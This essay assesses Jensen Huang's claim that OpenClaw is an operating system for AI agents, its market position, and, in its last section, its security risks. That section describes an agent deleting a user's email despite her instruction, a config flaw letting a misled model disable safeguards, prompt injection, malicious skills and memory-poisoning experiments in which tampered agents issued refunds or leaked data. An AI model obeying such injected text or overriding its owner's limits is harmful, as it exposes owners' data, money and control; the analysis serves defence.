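The description is too loose to show that OpenClaw is an operating system, because it also fits other kinds of software. A web browser opens files, shares memory among its tabs, starts other processes and takes input from a keyboard, camera or microphone. The description also includes breaking requests into steps, which operating systems don't do. Programmers and users do that, and in OpenClaw the language model does it.

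### What an operating system does

An operating system is the first layer of software above the hardware. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (Lin, Pao and colleagues, 2026) gives the textbook account of its duties. The operating system decides which program runs next, allocates memory, gives programs a uniform way to use files and devices, controls who can access what, and coordinates programs that run at the same time. Its core, the kernel, has complete control of the machine. A running program is called a process.

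Saving a document involves most of these duties. A word processor can't write to the disk directly, so it sends the kernel a request known as a system call. The kernel checks that the process may write to that folder, finds space and passes the data to the driver for that particular disk. The word processor therefore doesn't need separate code for each kind of disk. It also can't read the memory of the browser running beside it, because the kernel gives each process its own address space. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), which proposes a design for large systems of agents, treats this mediation as the key contribution of operating systems, because programs that never handle the hardware directly can't take or alter what belongs to one another.

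*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) matches the parts of OpenClaw and similar agents to those of an operating system. It pairs the harness with the kernel, tools with system calls, skills with programs, and the text in the prompt with memory. The comparison below draws on these pairs and on what OpenClaw's maintainers write about its limits.

| Duty of an operating system | Nearest equivalent in OpenClaw | Result |
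|---|---|---|
| Scheduling | Automations, and a queue for each conversation | Match |
| Starting, tracking and stopping processes | Sessions and sub-agents, though any command they run is a process of the host system | Partial |
| Giving each program its own memory | The Gateway chooses what goes into the prompt, but the results of different tools share it | Partial |
| Storing files | None; OpenClaw uses the host's file system | Absent |
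| A common way to use different devices | Channels do this for messaging services; the host handles hardware | Partial |
| Separating users | Roles for people who share a Gateway, but people who distrust one another need separate Gateways | Partial |
| Protecting the computer from programs | Rules on tools and a sandbox, which is off by default | Partial |
| Protecting programs from one another | None for plugins, which run inside the Gateway without a sandbox | Absent |
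| A stable interface for applications | A plugin kit with about 150 entry points, and a shared format for skills | Partial |

Scheduling is the only operating system function that OpenClaw fully matches. Huang counted things OpenClaw "could access", such as file systems, as if it provided them. Any program that opens a file has access to a file system, so his wording makes some of the gaps harder to see.

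### Objections to the argument

The simplest objection is that OpenClaw needs another operating system underneath it. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) describes how it connects the model to the files, command line and browsers of Windows, Linux or macOS. *CrabOS* (2026) classes the Gateway among agent systems that run continuously "above the host operating system". Hermes Agent is OpenClaw's closest rival, and its developers also use the term to mean the conventional operating system in their security policy, which OpenClaw's maintainers quote: "The only security boundary against an adversarial LLM is the operating system."

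Nvidia itself later presented OpenClaw as a program for Windows. On 1 June, eleven weeks after Huang compared OpenClaw to Windows, NVIDIA (2026) announced that OpenClaw and Hermes Agent would both have Windows apps. These would rely on new Windows features for identifying and containing agents, and OpenShell would add further rules. The Stack's *NVIDIA, MS tease tighter agent-native security primitives in Windows* suggests that Microsoft is turning agents into "first-class operating-system entities", meaning that Windows itself recognises and controls them, as it does users and processes.

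Still, running on top of another system doesn't settle whether OpenClaw is an operating system. The first versions of Windows ran on top of MS-DOS. Kubernetes runs on Linux, yet IBM researchers Steinder and Franke (2026) call it the operating system of the cloud in *Towards an Agent Operating System*, because it added guarantees that Linux alone didn't give. For example, it keeps customers apart across a group of servers and checks the health of the programs running there. OpenClaw's guarantees, such as allowing only one run at a time in each conversation, are small by comparison. *Quine* (2026) questions whether agents need a separate layer. It criticises agent frameworks for rebuilding, inside a single application, mechanisms that the operating system already has, such as switching between tasks.

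Another objection is that OpenClaw is less predictable than a kernel. A kernel picks the next process by a fixed rule. The Gateway also starts scheduled jobs by fixed rules, but the model decides what happens in each run and may choose differently given the same request. Steinder and Franke point out that operating systems assume programs behave the same way given the same input. Agents break that assumption, and many of their actions, such as sending an email or making a payment, are hard to undo. Reliability therefore has to come from the software around the model, which "must enforce what the agent's prompts can only request".

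Lin and colleagues deal with this problem by dividing an AI system into two "planes". The model produces possible actions in a probabilistic plane, and ordinary code in a deterministic plane controls what may happen. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026), written for an Open Compute Project group on shared infrastructure, starts from the same idea. It assumes that models can be wrong or under an attacker's influence, so it requires deterministic code to handle enforcement and doesn't require the kernel to run the model. On this view the Gateway could be an operating system that supervises the model. The objection is a problem for Huang mainly because he listed the model's planning alongside the Gateway's scheduling.

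The most damaging objection is that Huang's list leaves out protection. He addressed it a few minutes later, as the "one catch" that OpenShell would fix by restricting the agent from outside. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li et al., 2026) took 116 operating-system mechanisms from standard textbooks and looked for equivalents in today's agents, mostly programming agents such as Claude Code and Codex rather than OpenClaw. Only 11 had carried over intact, and 65 were missing. Most of those missing were protections, including separate levels of privilege, limits on resource use and records that the agent can't alter.

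Ring 0 is a processor's most privileged mode, which normally only the kernel uses. Li and colleagues chose the title because whatever the model outputs runs, by default, with the full authority of the account's owner, whether the model was following instructions from the owner or from a web page. They attribute this to agent developers treating the model as a cooperative part of the product, whereas operating system designers expected some programs to be hostile.

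Pirch and colleagues found a similar gap in OpenClaw, which Li and colleagues hadn't studied. None of the four agents they examined, including OpenClaw and NemoClaw, kept the results of one tool away from the next, so a malicious result could steer everything that followed. They also compared agents to "software in the pre-OS days" because a skill can reach files or the network in its own way instead of through one controlled route. That was in May, and OpenClaw has since gained more safeguards, such as an optional list of permitted destinations for some of its network traffic, which the maintainers added in August. The sandbox was still off by default, though, and the maintainers describe the default installation as an assistant for a single trusted user.

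Lack of protection alone doesn't disqualify OpenClaw as an operating system. MS-DOS and the original Mac system let one program overwrite another's memory, and people still called them operating systems. But personal computers in the 1980s mostly ran programs their owners had chosen to install. An OpenClaw agent reads email and web pages from strangers and may act on what they contain, so it needs protection more than those systems did.

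Some security researchers accept the label for this reason. Li and colleagues count an agent as an operating system if it shares the computer's resources among several activities, requires them to use a fixed set of tools to reach anything outside, and keeps information that affects later sessions. OpenClaw largely meets these conditions, except that plugins can bypass the tools. *SafeClawBench*, a set of security tests, treats OpenClaw and similar agents as "a second operating system" inside the user's environment. *ClawKeeper* (2026) compares OpenClaw to Windows and macOS, and its own security tool to antivirus software. Huang used the comparison to show how much OpenClaw can do, but these researchers use it to explain the level of protection such a program needs.

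### The idea before Huang

Karpathy (2023), a founding member of OpenAI, compared LLMs to an operating system before Huang did. On 28 September 2023 he posted that they were coming to look less like a chatbot and more like "the kernel process of a new Operating System", one that coordinates text, sound and images and runs code. He developed the comparison that November in an introductory talk on LLMs, adding tools and a file system, as Willison noted at the time.

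In Karpathy's version, the model is the operating system. As Transcripts Wiki's *LLM OS* summarises it, the context window (the limited amount of text a model can take in at once) corresponds to a computer's working memory, and web search or a calculator corresponds to a peripheral. GPT, Claude and Gemini are the equivalents of Windows and macOS. A harness such as OpenClaw has no obvious place in this scheme, and it is certainly not the operating system. *LLM as OS, Agents as Apps*, which followed in December 2023, has much the same arrangement, with the model as the kernel and agents as the applications.

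*AIOS* (2024) moved the kernel out of the model and into the software around it. Its kernel breaks agents' requests into system calls, such as generating text or reading and writing memory. A scheduler places these calls in queues for the model, memory, storage and tools. The model is one of the resources the kernel shares among agents, much like a processor. Huang described something close to this two years later, but AIOS is more like a conventional operating system than OpenClaw is, because AIOS handles requests from many separate agent programs.

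Researchers have since developed the idea in several ways. *LiteCUA* (2025) lists UFO2, a desktop "agent OS" that works within Windows, among the successors to AIOS. CrabOS moves agents' stored information and permissions from the harness into the operating system. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* adds a layer that interprets agents' actions, because a conventional kernel tracks only files, processes and network connections. That kernel still handles final enforcement on each machine. *AgentKernel* (2026) finds that many agent programs now use words such as "kernel" and "scheduling" but enforce very different things. One of them, OpenFang, applies its security rules to every agent it hosts but makes them optional for agents running elsewhere.

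People disagree even about which part of a computer the model resembles. Karpathy compares it to the kernel, while AIOS treats it as something like the processor. Pirch and colleagues treat it as an untrusted user whose requests the kernel must check, and Huang sees it as a resource that OpenClaw can call on. Lin and colleagues describe this as a conflict of metaphors and warn that resembling an operating system is not the same as being one. If the same model can fill four roles, the analogy can't by itself show that a harness is the operating system.

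### Operating systems as platforms

The best reply on Huang's behalf is that he was comparing what Windows and OpenClaw made possible, not their technical design. Most people bought Windows computers for the programs rather than the kernel, and companies wrote those programs because so many people had Windows. Right after his list of functions, Huang said that OpenClaw had made personal agents possible just as Windows had made personal computers possible. Fierce Network reports that he returned to the point with journalists the next day, saying that any company could branch from OpenClaw and build its own agents on top.

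Being a platform in this sense is different from being an operating system in the technical sense. A research operating system can perform every duty in the table and have no applications. HTML doesn't handle hardware, scheduling or protection, yet Huang rightly included it among the technologies on which whole industries were built. The functions he lists support only the claim that OpenClaw is an operating system in the technical sense, but his advice to companies depends on its being a platform.

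The technical claim would be true only if every action by the model, a skill or a plugin had to pass through code that none of them could change or bypass. OpenClaw would also have to isolate programs and users from one another, and do all this in an ordinary installation. An expert can partly meet these requirements today by turning on the sandbox for every session, making the workspace read-only and giving each person a limited role. But plugins would still run inside the Gateway, so the owner would have to trust each one.

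The platform claim would be true if many outside developers wrote software for OpenClaw, if that software kept working as OpenClaw changed, and if moving to another harness meant giving up something valuable. The first condition looks the best supported. Developers can add messaging services, models and tools as plugins, and OpenClaw can also run the harnesses of Codex, GitHub Copilot and Claude Code through plugins. Pirch and colleagues found marketplaces offering more than a million skills for OpenClaw and similar agents, although a skill takes far less work to write than a Windows program.

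Stability is harder to claim for OpenClaw, which its developers largely rebuilt in August. Steinder and Franke regard stability as the real test of a platform. In their history, a new kind of computing begins with many incompatible experiments, then people agree on a few basic concepts and exactly what each one guarantees, and finally the industry settles on them. Unix went through this before POSIX, a standard that let the same program run on different companies' versions of the system and served developers for some thirty years. Kubernetes did the same for the cloud. Their July paper places agents in the experimental stage and calls an agent operating system something this era "requires and does not yet have", although Huang had announced four months earlier that one existed.

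They support this by saying that a skill written for one harness doesn't transfer to another. That claim is too strong for OpenClaw. Its skills follow a format that other agents share, and it can install plugin packages made for Codex, Claude and the programming tool Cursor. But this openness weakens the comparison with Windows. Microsoft kept many of its customers because their programs ran nowhere else, whereas an owner who leaves OpenClaw can take many skills along. If shared formats become standard, the formats will be the stable platform for developers, and OpenClaw would be more like one of several versions of Unix.

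Nvidia's page for NemoClaw shows that users can already replace OpenClaw with a different harness by changing one setting in the installation command. OpenClaw's maintainers also make a smaller claim than Huang did. They call the program an agent and a harness, and when they bring up Linux, they use it as an example of a project that has lasted because a neutral organisation looks after it.

Jerry Chen, a venture capitalist at Greylock, says in *OpenClaw's ChatGPT moment sparks concern that AI models are becoming commodities* that OpenClaw might become the standard, as Linux did, or be "just the first of many" operating systems for agents. Chen's firm has invested in Anthropic, which sells a competing agent, so he has some interest in the second outcome. But history also supports caution, since Steinder and Franke estimate that conventional and cloud operating systems each took about a decade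 to standardise, and OpenClaw was 16 weeks old when Huang called it the operating system for personal AI agents.

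## Whether every company needs an OpenClaw strategy

Huang was right that companies, especially those that sell software, have to decide what to do about agents. Events since his keynote give much less support to the idea that they need a plan for OpenClaw in particular. Microsoft built a product on it, and China's largest cloud providers offered it to customers. But a company can replace OpenClaw without giving up much, and Nvidia's own package now includes two alternatives.

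### The argument and its precedents

Huang began with how companies use software today. Data centres hold a company's files, and employees work on them with tools sold by software firms. Agents would use those tools in the employees' place. A software firm could then rent out an agent that already knows a specialised field, instead of a tool that somebody has to learn. Huang predicted that every company selling software as a service (SaaS), which customers rent over the internet, would eventually sell agents as a service. According to Nvidia's transcript, he said this would turn a $2 trillion industry into a "multi trillion dollar" one.

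OpenClaw comes into the argument because an industry making that change needs common software to build on. Linux, HTML and Kubernetes had each turned up at exactly the right time, Huang said, and OpenClaw had now done the same. All three did standardise something that companies couldn't avoid:

- Linux gave server programs one free system to run on, whoever made the hardware. Most cloud servers came to use it, so firms that sold server software had to support it.
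- HTML standardised the way to write a web page, so that any browser could display it. A company without web pages was invisible to customers who had moved online.
- Kubernetes standardised the way to describe how a program should run across many servers. By mid-2018 Amazon, Microsoft and Google all sold it as a service, and suppliers wrote their software to fit.

The history of HTML supports Huang's case less than he suggested, because HTML is a format and OpenClaw is a program. In 1995 most people browsed the web with Netscape Navigator. Companies were right to take the web seriously that year, but those that tied their plans to Netscape had reason to regret it by the end of the decade. Their HTML pages worked just as well in other browsers. The closest equivalent to HTML here is the shared format for skills, which OpenClaw uses but doesn't control.

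Kubernetes is a closer match, since it runs other programs. It appeared in 2014 and competed with Docker Swarm and Apache Mesos for about three years. Companies that waited for a winner could still adopt Kubernetes afterwards, when the cloud providers would do much of the work for them. Huang wanted companies to decide 16 weeks after OpenClaw's first release.

He had also picked three projects that succeeded. NASA and the hosting company Rackspace launched OpenStack, a free system for building clouds, in 2010, and it too had the backing of much of the industry. HP built a public cloud on OpenStack but closed that cloud in January 2016. Early enthusiasm would not have reliably predicted which of these projects would last.

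### Agents in general and OpenClaw in particular

Huang did not distinguish between needing a strategy for OpenClaw and needing one for AI agents in general. He told companies to have an OpenClaw strategy and, in the same sentence, "an agentic system strategy". Several minutes later, while thanking Nvidia's partners, he said that software companies needed an agent strategy and an open source strategy, but did not mention OpenClaw in that sentence.

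The broad claim has held up well. Anthropic introduced Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, in mid-January 2026, and by 9 March Microsoft's shares had fallen more than 14 per cent. Fortune (2026) connected the fall with investors' fear that agents would reduce the need for conventional software subscriptions. Share prices fall for many reasons, so this is better evidence of what investors feared than of what customers were doing. In *Satya Nadella Called OpenClaw a 'Virus.'* (Barry, 2026), Laura Stash, an executive at iTech, said that most of the discussion a year earlier had been about ethics, security and whether to deploy agents at all, and that by June companies were already connecting them to everyday work.

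Even so, "every company" is too broad. Huang's reasoning applies to firms that sell software, because a customer might replace their product with an agent. A haulage firm or a dental practice buys software but doesn't sell it, and its first agent may well come as a feature of an office package it already pays for. The business will need rules on what the agent may read and who approves its actions, but those rules would be much the same whichever harness the supplier chose.

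A strategy for OpenClaw itself makes sense for a company that would lose something by choosing another harness or waiting to choose one. Whether it would depends on how strongly OpenClaw retains its users.

### How hard OpenClaw is to leave

Near the start of the same keynote, Huang explained what makes a platform last, using the example of CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its GPUs, which turned 20 this year. He said the hardest thing to achieve is the installed base, the number of machines already running the platform. CUDA runs on hundreds of millions of GPUs and other systems, which attract developers. The developers' breakthroughs open new markets, and those markets lead to more machines running CUDA. OpenClaw had no comparable installed base in March and still doesn't. Even a generous estimate based on its downloads gives it several million users.

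Customers also stay with a platform because their applications run only there, it holds their data, they have learned its interface, or the people they deal with use it too. Most of these reasons apply only weakly to OpenClaw.

OpenClaw's skills are the easiest part to move, since other agents can read the same format. A company that has written its own OpenClaw plugin would have to rewrite it for another harness, so a company that wants to be able to leave should put as much as it can into skills.

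Data could tie companies down more. NVIDIA's *What Do Claws Mean for the Future of Agents?* (2026) argues that agents become more valuable the longer they run, because they learn from months of work and absorb knowledge about the organisation. If that is right, an agent's memory would be the most damaging thing to lose. But OpenClaw keeps its long-term memory in ordinary text files on the owner's machine, which another harness can read.

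"Harness doesn't matter, the process does," Brad Groux, a former OpenClaw maintainer who co-founded the firm Digital Meld, argued at a conference on personal agents, according to ClawBeat's *What Microsoft's Openclaw Reversal Means for Picking a Harness* (2026), a machine-written summary. Before he meets a new client, Groux has an agent read the background and write a full product specification, so the first call can become a demonstration. He says the client's own data is the part a competitor can't copy. This view suits Groux, who works with clients rather than selling a harness. Still, a former maintainer might have been expected to defend OpenClaw, and he has been trying Hermes Agent alongside it.

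The interface does little to lock companies in to OpenClaw, because employees reach the agent through a messaging app and a replacement can answer in the same chat under the same name. A company's customers and suppliers don't need to use OpenClaw either, since the agent can email anyone. A bigger community finds more bugs and writes more plugins, but this is a modest advantage.

A company switching from OpenClaw would still have to recreate scheduled jobs, reconnect accounts and put the new harness through a security review. A firm that has spent months getting OpenClaw approved won't be keen to start again, though switching would be a far smaller job than replacing a large body of software written for CUDA.

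Much of OpenClaw's appeal is that it makes language models interchangeable. An owner can change from Claude to GPT and keep the same agent. *OpenClaw's ChatGPT moment sparks concern that AI models are becoming commodities* describes the concern this raises. Software that installs any of several harnesses, as NemoClaw now does, can make harnesses such as OpenClaw interchangeable too.

### China's enthusiasm

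The best early evidence for Huang's claim came from China. On 11 March people queued at Baidu's headquarters in Beijing to have OpenClaw installed on their laptops, and a video in the keynote mentioned hundreds more "queuing up for lobsters" in Shenzhen. Tencent, Baidu and Alibaba were already offering it through their clouds. Dastin thought some of China's older internet companies were doing roughly what Huang recommended by embracing OpenClaw "or anything like it". They were under pressure to try something, as MiniMax, a model developer founded in December 2021, had just overtaken Baidu in market value, at about $42 billion.

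The queues also show how hard the program was to install. The Daily Upside's *Nvidia embraces red hot agentic AI tool OpenClaw* named awkward set-up and security as the program's two big weaknesses. A hosted version removes the set-up work, but the customer then depends on Tencent or Alibaba at least as much as on OpenClaw.

The sellers don't depend much on OpenClaw either. A cloud provider earns rent on the server whichever harness runs there, and a model developer such as Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, earns money on tokens, which an agent uses in large numbers when it works all day. These companies had good reason to promote OpenClaw in March and would have equally good reason to promote its successor. China's government, meanwhile, was warning its own staff that OpenClaw could leak their data. A queue in March is also weak evidence of use in December, particularly for a free program that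 people could try for an afternoon and abandon.

### Microsoft's change of position

Microsoft is a more telling case, because it began as a critic and had its own agent products to protect. Digital Today, citing a memo obtained by The Information, reported that Microsoft's AI safety staff had sent all employees a security review concluding that OpenClaw was not a "solved version of computer use". In March, chief executive Satya Nadella told a Morgan Stanley audience that OpenClaw was innovative but that he couldn't release it, because people would have considered it "Microsoft launching a virus". Huang praised OpenClaw at a Morgan Stanley conference the same month.

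Part of Microsoft, however, was already adopting OpenClaw. Omar Shahine, a corporate vice president, had been using it at home to draft emails and check concert ticket prices. He showed colleagues a version for work on 26 February, and by 31 March he had a new job bringing OpenClaw to Microsoft 365, the company's office package. GeekWire (2026) reported that his team's desktop program, ClawPilot, had more than 3,000 daily users inside Microsoft on 1 May, up from 100 a week earlier. Barry's figure, published in June, is over 1,000 internal testers, including Nadella. The two counts may cover different groups, and both are small for a company of roughly 200,000 people.

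At its Build conference on 2 June, Microsoft announced Scout, an agent that works across its email, chat and file storage. Microsoft described it as "powered by OpenClaw open-source technology". Fortune's *Microsoft moves to remain AI's center of gravity* (2026) reported that Nadella brought Steinberger on stage. *Microsoft embraces OpenClaw* (Heath, 2026) counted 28 mentions of OpenClaw in the keynote and five of OpenAI, Microsoft's long-standing partner. Microsoft also promised to contribute its security measures to OpenClaw.

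Zbyněk Sopuch, the chief technology officer of the data security firm Safetica, told Barry that competitive pressure explained the reversal and "will almost always win in the end". That is probably part of the reason, but Scout was also a different product from the one Nadella had refused to release. Each agent has its own account in Entra, the system companies use to manage their employees' access. Users have to approve every action that changes something, according to Runtime's *How Microsoft took on the OpenClaw fad*. In May, Microsoft's security team was still advising people not to run OpenClaw itself on an ordinary work computer. The company had accepted OpenClaw as a component under its own controls, but had not withdrawn its objections to the program as most people used it.

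Microsoft's internal documents on Scout, first reported by 404 Media, describe the intended users as workers who "have never heard of OpenClaw and will never open a terminal". The first phase of the plan was titled "Make people addicted", and the documents proposed a collection of skills and tools that people would depend on every day. Nadella told about 50 senior engineers that addiction was "absolutely not a goal", as quoted in The Decoder's *Satya Nadella publicly torches a VP's plan*. The everyday tools matter more here than the title. Microsoft planned to use them to attach customers to Scout and the company data in Microsoft 365, and OpenClaw lacks that kind of attachment.

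By autumn Microsoft was promoting the product as Autopilot. *Copilot at Microsoft Ignite* (Spataro, 2026) announced on 17 November that Autopilot was starting to reach customers in Frontier, the company's early-access programme. The owner gives Autopilot a name and a goal and lets it work in the background for days or weeks (Quickenden, 2026, *Copilot Autopilot is coming…*). In a stage demonstration, an Autopilot called Sebastian had prepared 40 replies to chat messages for its owner to check. Customers pay for Autopilot by use, on top of the $30 Copilot licence.

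Autopilot very likely grew out of the OpenClaw project. Microsoft had introduced Scout as its "first Autopilot agent", and Shahine's ClawPilot assistant was called Sebastien. These links don't establish how much OpenClaw code Autopilot still contains. Quickenden presents Autopilot as an alternative to OpenClaw and calls its approach "fundamentally different" because Microsoft designed it around companies' existing accounts, permissions and security software. A company that buys Autopilot may be running software derived from OpenClaw, but its strategy is built around Microsoft rather than OpenClaw.

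### Rival products

The other large AI companies have moved in the same direction. Willison named two big attractions of OpenClaw, controlling a personal computer from a phone and running jobs on a schedule, and wrote that Anthropic's Claude Code had no documented way to do the second. He corrected this in an update to the post because Anthropic had announced recurring tasks for Cowork that day. Google introduced Spark, an autonomous agent in its Workspace office programs, which *Microsoft Announces AI Autopilot* describes as another possible response to OpenClaw. OpenAI, which employs Steinberger and sponsors OpenClaw, has its own product, dot, and Quickenden compares Autopilot to it.

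The technology writer M.G. Siegler had bet that almost everyone would still be using ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude a year later, because they are great products. He also expected their makers to offer their own versions of whatever proved popular in OpenClaw. He thought most people would never buy a Mac mini just to run an agent at home. The products that have appeared since fit his prediction, although Microsoft used OpenClaw's code as well as its idea.

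These services are easier to start using and come with a supplier to call when something breaks. OpenClaw offers a wider choice of models and can run on the owner's hardware. Self-hosting might matter a great deal to a hospital or law firm that can't send its files to an outside company, provided it also runs the model locally. It matters much less to a business that already keeps its email and documents with Microsoft or Google.

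A company that wants a self-hosted agent can also choose one of OpenClaw's open source competitors. Hermes Agent is the largest, and it gained GitHub stars faster than OpenClaw over the summer. NanoClaw is a narrower alternative. ZeroClaw is a single program with built-in sandboxing that connects to more than 70 model providers and 30 messaging channels, according to OpenAlternative's *ZeroClaw*. The directory recommends it as a replacement for several commercial agents, including OpenAI's.

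Nvidia has acted on this itself by letting NemoClaw users install Hermes Agent or LangChain Deep Agents instead of OpenClaw. Nvidia's *Explore and Build Claws* has beginner's demonstrations for both Hermes and OpenClaw. Offering the choice is sensible product design, and it fits the broad version of Huang's advice. It is hard to reconcile with the narrow version, because Huang had compared OpenClaw to Windows and Nvidia now treats it as one of three options.

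Huang seems to have followed his own advice. The Next Platform's *Nvidia Says OpenClaw Is To Agentic AI What GPT Was To Chattybots* (2026) reports him saying that OpenClaw runs throughout Nvidia and does everything from developing tools to writing code. But most companies lack Nvidia's thousands of engineers who can configure and repair such a program. The obvious choice for them would be OpenClaw Enterprise, a version with central control, audit records and separation between groups of users. In mid-November, eight months after Huang told every company in the world to have an OpenClaw strategy, Quickenden found that the developers of OpenClaw Enterprise still classed it as pre-1.0 software for internal pilots, so it was not ready for normal use.

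There are no dependable market shares to settle how the products compare.

### Nine months later

Four days after the keynote, the hosts of TechCrunch's Equity podcast discussed Huang's advice in an episode called *Nvidia has an OpenClaw strategy. Do you?* (2026). One doubt was whether people would even remember OpenClaw a year later.

The project is clearly still active with three months of that year left. Version 2.0 came out in August, an October release added full backups and a way to discover installed skills (OpenClaw, *v2026.10.1*, 2026), and another release followed in November. The documentation now has a page on OpenClaw and Hermes Agent, in a section on why people should choose OpenClaw. The maintainers would have less need for such a page if OpenClaw were already a settled standard.

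Programmers and IT departments will probably still remember OpenClaw's name in March, but the office workers Microsoft intended Scout for may never learn it, even if some of OpenClaw's code is answering their email.

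## The security risks of giving OpenClaw access

Huang's "one catch" is a real problem in an ordinary OpenClaw installation. An agent that can read sensitive information, run code and communicate externally can do far more harm than an agent with only one of those abilities. OpenClaw's default settings place fairly strict limits on who can give the agent orders, but few on what it can do once something it reads has misled it.

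Suppose an agent that handles a company's invoices can read files, run code and send email. It could receive a message from a supposed supplier asking for salary data, find the payroll file, extract the figures with a short script and send them back. No access rule would stop it, because the company granted every permission it used. Each ability would be less dangerous alone. If the agent could only read files, it might see the payroll but couldn't pass it on. If it could only run code, on a machine with nothing valuable on it, it could at worst break the machine. If it could only send email, it might embarrass the company but would have no secrets to reveal.

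In Nvidia's transcript, Huang says an agent could read and send out employee, supply chain and financial information. He doesn't mention how a stranger's request reaches the agent. Willison had included that step, exposure to untrusted content, in the "lethal trifecta" he described in June 2025, along with private data and external communication. By his account, an agent can leak data without running code, although running code makes the possible damage worse.

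Owners can't avoid the problem by severely limiting the agent's access, because it needs that access to be useful. Shea-Blymyer, a Georgetown University researcher, told Fortune (2026) that more access makes these systems more interesting and more dangerous.

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection means hiding instructions in material that an agent will read, in the hope that the agent will obey them as if they came from its user. Conventional software can keep commands apart from data, so a database can store a customer's name as a name even if it looks like a command. A language model receives everything as text and can't reliably tell its user's words from a stranger's. *Uncovering Security Threats and Architecting Defenses in Autonomous Agents* (Ying, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that, while summarising a web page, reads hidden instructions to send a private file. The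 agent can send the file with the same tools it uses for legitimate work.

A stranger who messages an OpenClaw agent directly normally gets a pairing code instead of an answer, and the owner decides whether to let them in. But the stranger can still reach the agent through anything it reads. Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, list files, photos from a connected phone and search results among the possible routes. These IBM researchers analysed the design of OpenClaw's code as it stood in February 2026. (The penetration tests in their title were of two commercial products, in 2025.)

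They also pointed out that OpenClaw usually runs with its owner's full privileges and can reach its own code and settings. In theory, a hidden instruction could make the agent switch off its own safeguards. OSV's *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes*, an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes a weakness of this type. The Gateway blocked the model from changing settings on a protected list, but the maintainers updated that list by hand, and it fell behind as OpenClaw grew. A misled model with access to the owner's settings tool could save unsafe changes to settings missing from the list, including some that affected how OpenClaw ran commands.

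### Malicious skills

When a user installs a skill written by a stranger, the agent works from that stranger's instructions and sometimes runs their code. In January, Cisco's AI security team tested one third-party skill and found that it sent data out and used prompt injection without the user's knowledge. The team also criticised the skill repository for not checking submissions well enough to keep such skills out.

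A Cisco study found at least one vulnerability in 26 per cent of about 31,000 public agent skills, according to Wang and colleagues' survey *Security of OpenClaw Agents*. A vulnerability is only a weakness that somebody could exploit, so most of these were probably the result of carelessness rather than malice. But the security firm Koi Security reported 341 malicious skills on ClawHub, OpenClaw's public marketplace.

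By February the project was checking skills with VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, according to Eykholt and colleagues. Such scanners are good at recognising known malicious programs but less good at detecting harmful instructions written in ordinary English.

### Corrupted memory

An attacker who gets a false note into an agent's long-term memory can influence the agent long after the original email or conversation is gone. In *Your Agent, Their Asset*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested how much this changes an agent's behaviour. They ran OpenClaw on a Mac mini with working connections to Gmail and the payment service Stripe. They used their own accounts and kept Stripe in test mode, so no real money moved.

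The team designed 12 scenarios. Six involved leaking private data, such as emailing the owner's passport scan to an attacker, and six involved actions that are hard to undo, such as refunding every recent charge. They made each request first to an untouched agent, then again after tampering with the agent's memory, its skills or its identity files, which contain its personality, its owner's profile and its standing rules. In nearly all the tampering tests, the harmful request came in a later session. They ran 88 cases on each model, five times per case, and counted an attack as successful only if the agent acted without asking for confirmation.

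| What the team tampered with | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.0% | 25.0% | 26.7% | 36.7% | 24.6% |
| Memory | 44.2% | 80.8% | 89.2% | 83.3% | 74.4% |
| Identity files | 33.1% | 63.1% | 85.4% | 75.4% | 64.3% |
| Skills | 55.4% | 57.7% | 88.5% | 71.5% | 68.3% |

The refund scenario shows why false memories worked so well. Without tampering, the agent treated a batch of refunds as a serious financial step and asked before issuing them. After the researchers planted a note saying that the owner did this regularly, the agent treated a request for "the usual refund pass" as routine and issued the refunds.

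Harmful written instructions in skills succeeded against Opus 4.6 in only 3.3 per cent of cases, but harmful scripts succeeded every time because the model ran them without reading them. Scripts succeeded against GPT-5.4 in 77.1 per cent of cases, because it sometimes read them and refused.

The team then tested several defences on Sonnet 4.5, the model most vulnerable to the attacks. The best was a security skill that gave the agent a checklist to go through before acting. It cut the attack success rate to 17.5 per cent for memory attacks and 9.2 per cent for identity attacks, but only to 63.8 per cent for malicious skills. The average success rate across the three kinds of attack was 49.6 per cent with safety facts added to the agent's memory, and 59.9 per cent with safety rules added to its standing instructions.

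In a separate test on all four models, Wang and colleagues told the agent to wait for its owner's approval before changing its memory or identity files. The share of malicious changes it accepted fell from 87 to 5 per cent, but the share of legitimate changes it accepted also fell, from 100 to about 6 per cent. The researchers see this as a trade-off between safety and an agent's ability to learn. An owner could still approve the legitimate changes, but would have to review nearly everything the agent tried to save.

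The researchers sent their prompts through Telegram, as an owner would, so these figures measure what happens after an attacker has reached the agent, not how often a stranger could carry out such an attack. Newer models have since replaced all four that they tested. OpenClaw 2.0 labels untrusted memories, which should make some memory attacks harder but doesn't protect against a harmful script inside a skill.

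### Exposed installations

By default, the Gateway accepts connections only from the computer it runs on. Owners can open it to the network to reach it from elsewhere. If they don't require a password or other login, anyone who finds the address can give the agent orders and use the accounts connected to it.

Counts of OpenClaw installations that anyone can reach over the internet range from 135,000 in ClawBeat's October summary to more than 220,000 in a HackMag headline. Wang and colleagues cite the HackMag article for the number of "deployed instances", but its headline is about exposed ones. Neither count shows how many lacked a login.

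Keeping the Gateway private didn't always prevent attacks. A flaw, CVE-2026-25253, could give an attacker the token that protected the Gateway if the owner clicked a malicious link, and the attacker could then run commands. The project fixed this on 30 January. Oasis Security separately reported that a malicious web page could take over an agent on a visitor's computer, without a plug-in or any action beyond opening the page.

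### Mistakes without an attacker

The best-known OpenClaw accident happened to Meta's director of alignment, who works on making AI systems do what people intend. Her agent deleted her email although she had told it not to. Ying and colleagues trace the failure to compaction, the process OpenClaw uses to shorten long conversations. The amount of email triggered compaction, which removed her instruction.

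Her rule was only a sentence in the conversation. Putting it in the agent's standing instructions would have kept it from disappearing, but removing the agent's ability to delete email would have been much safer.

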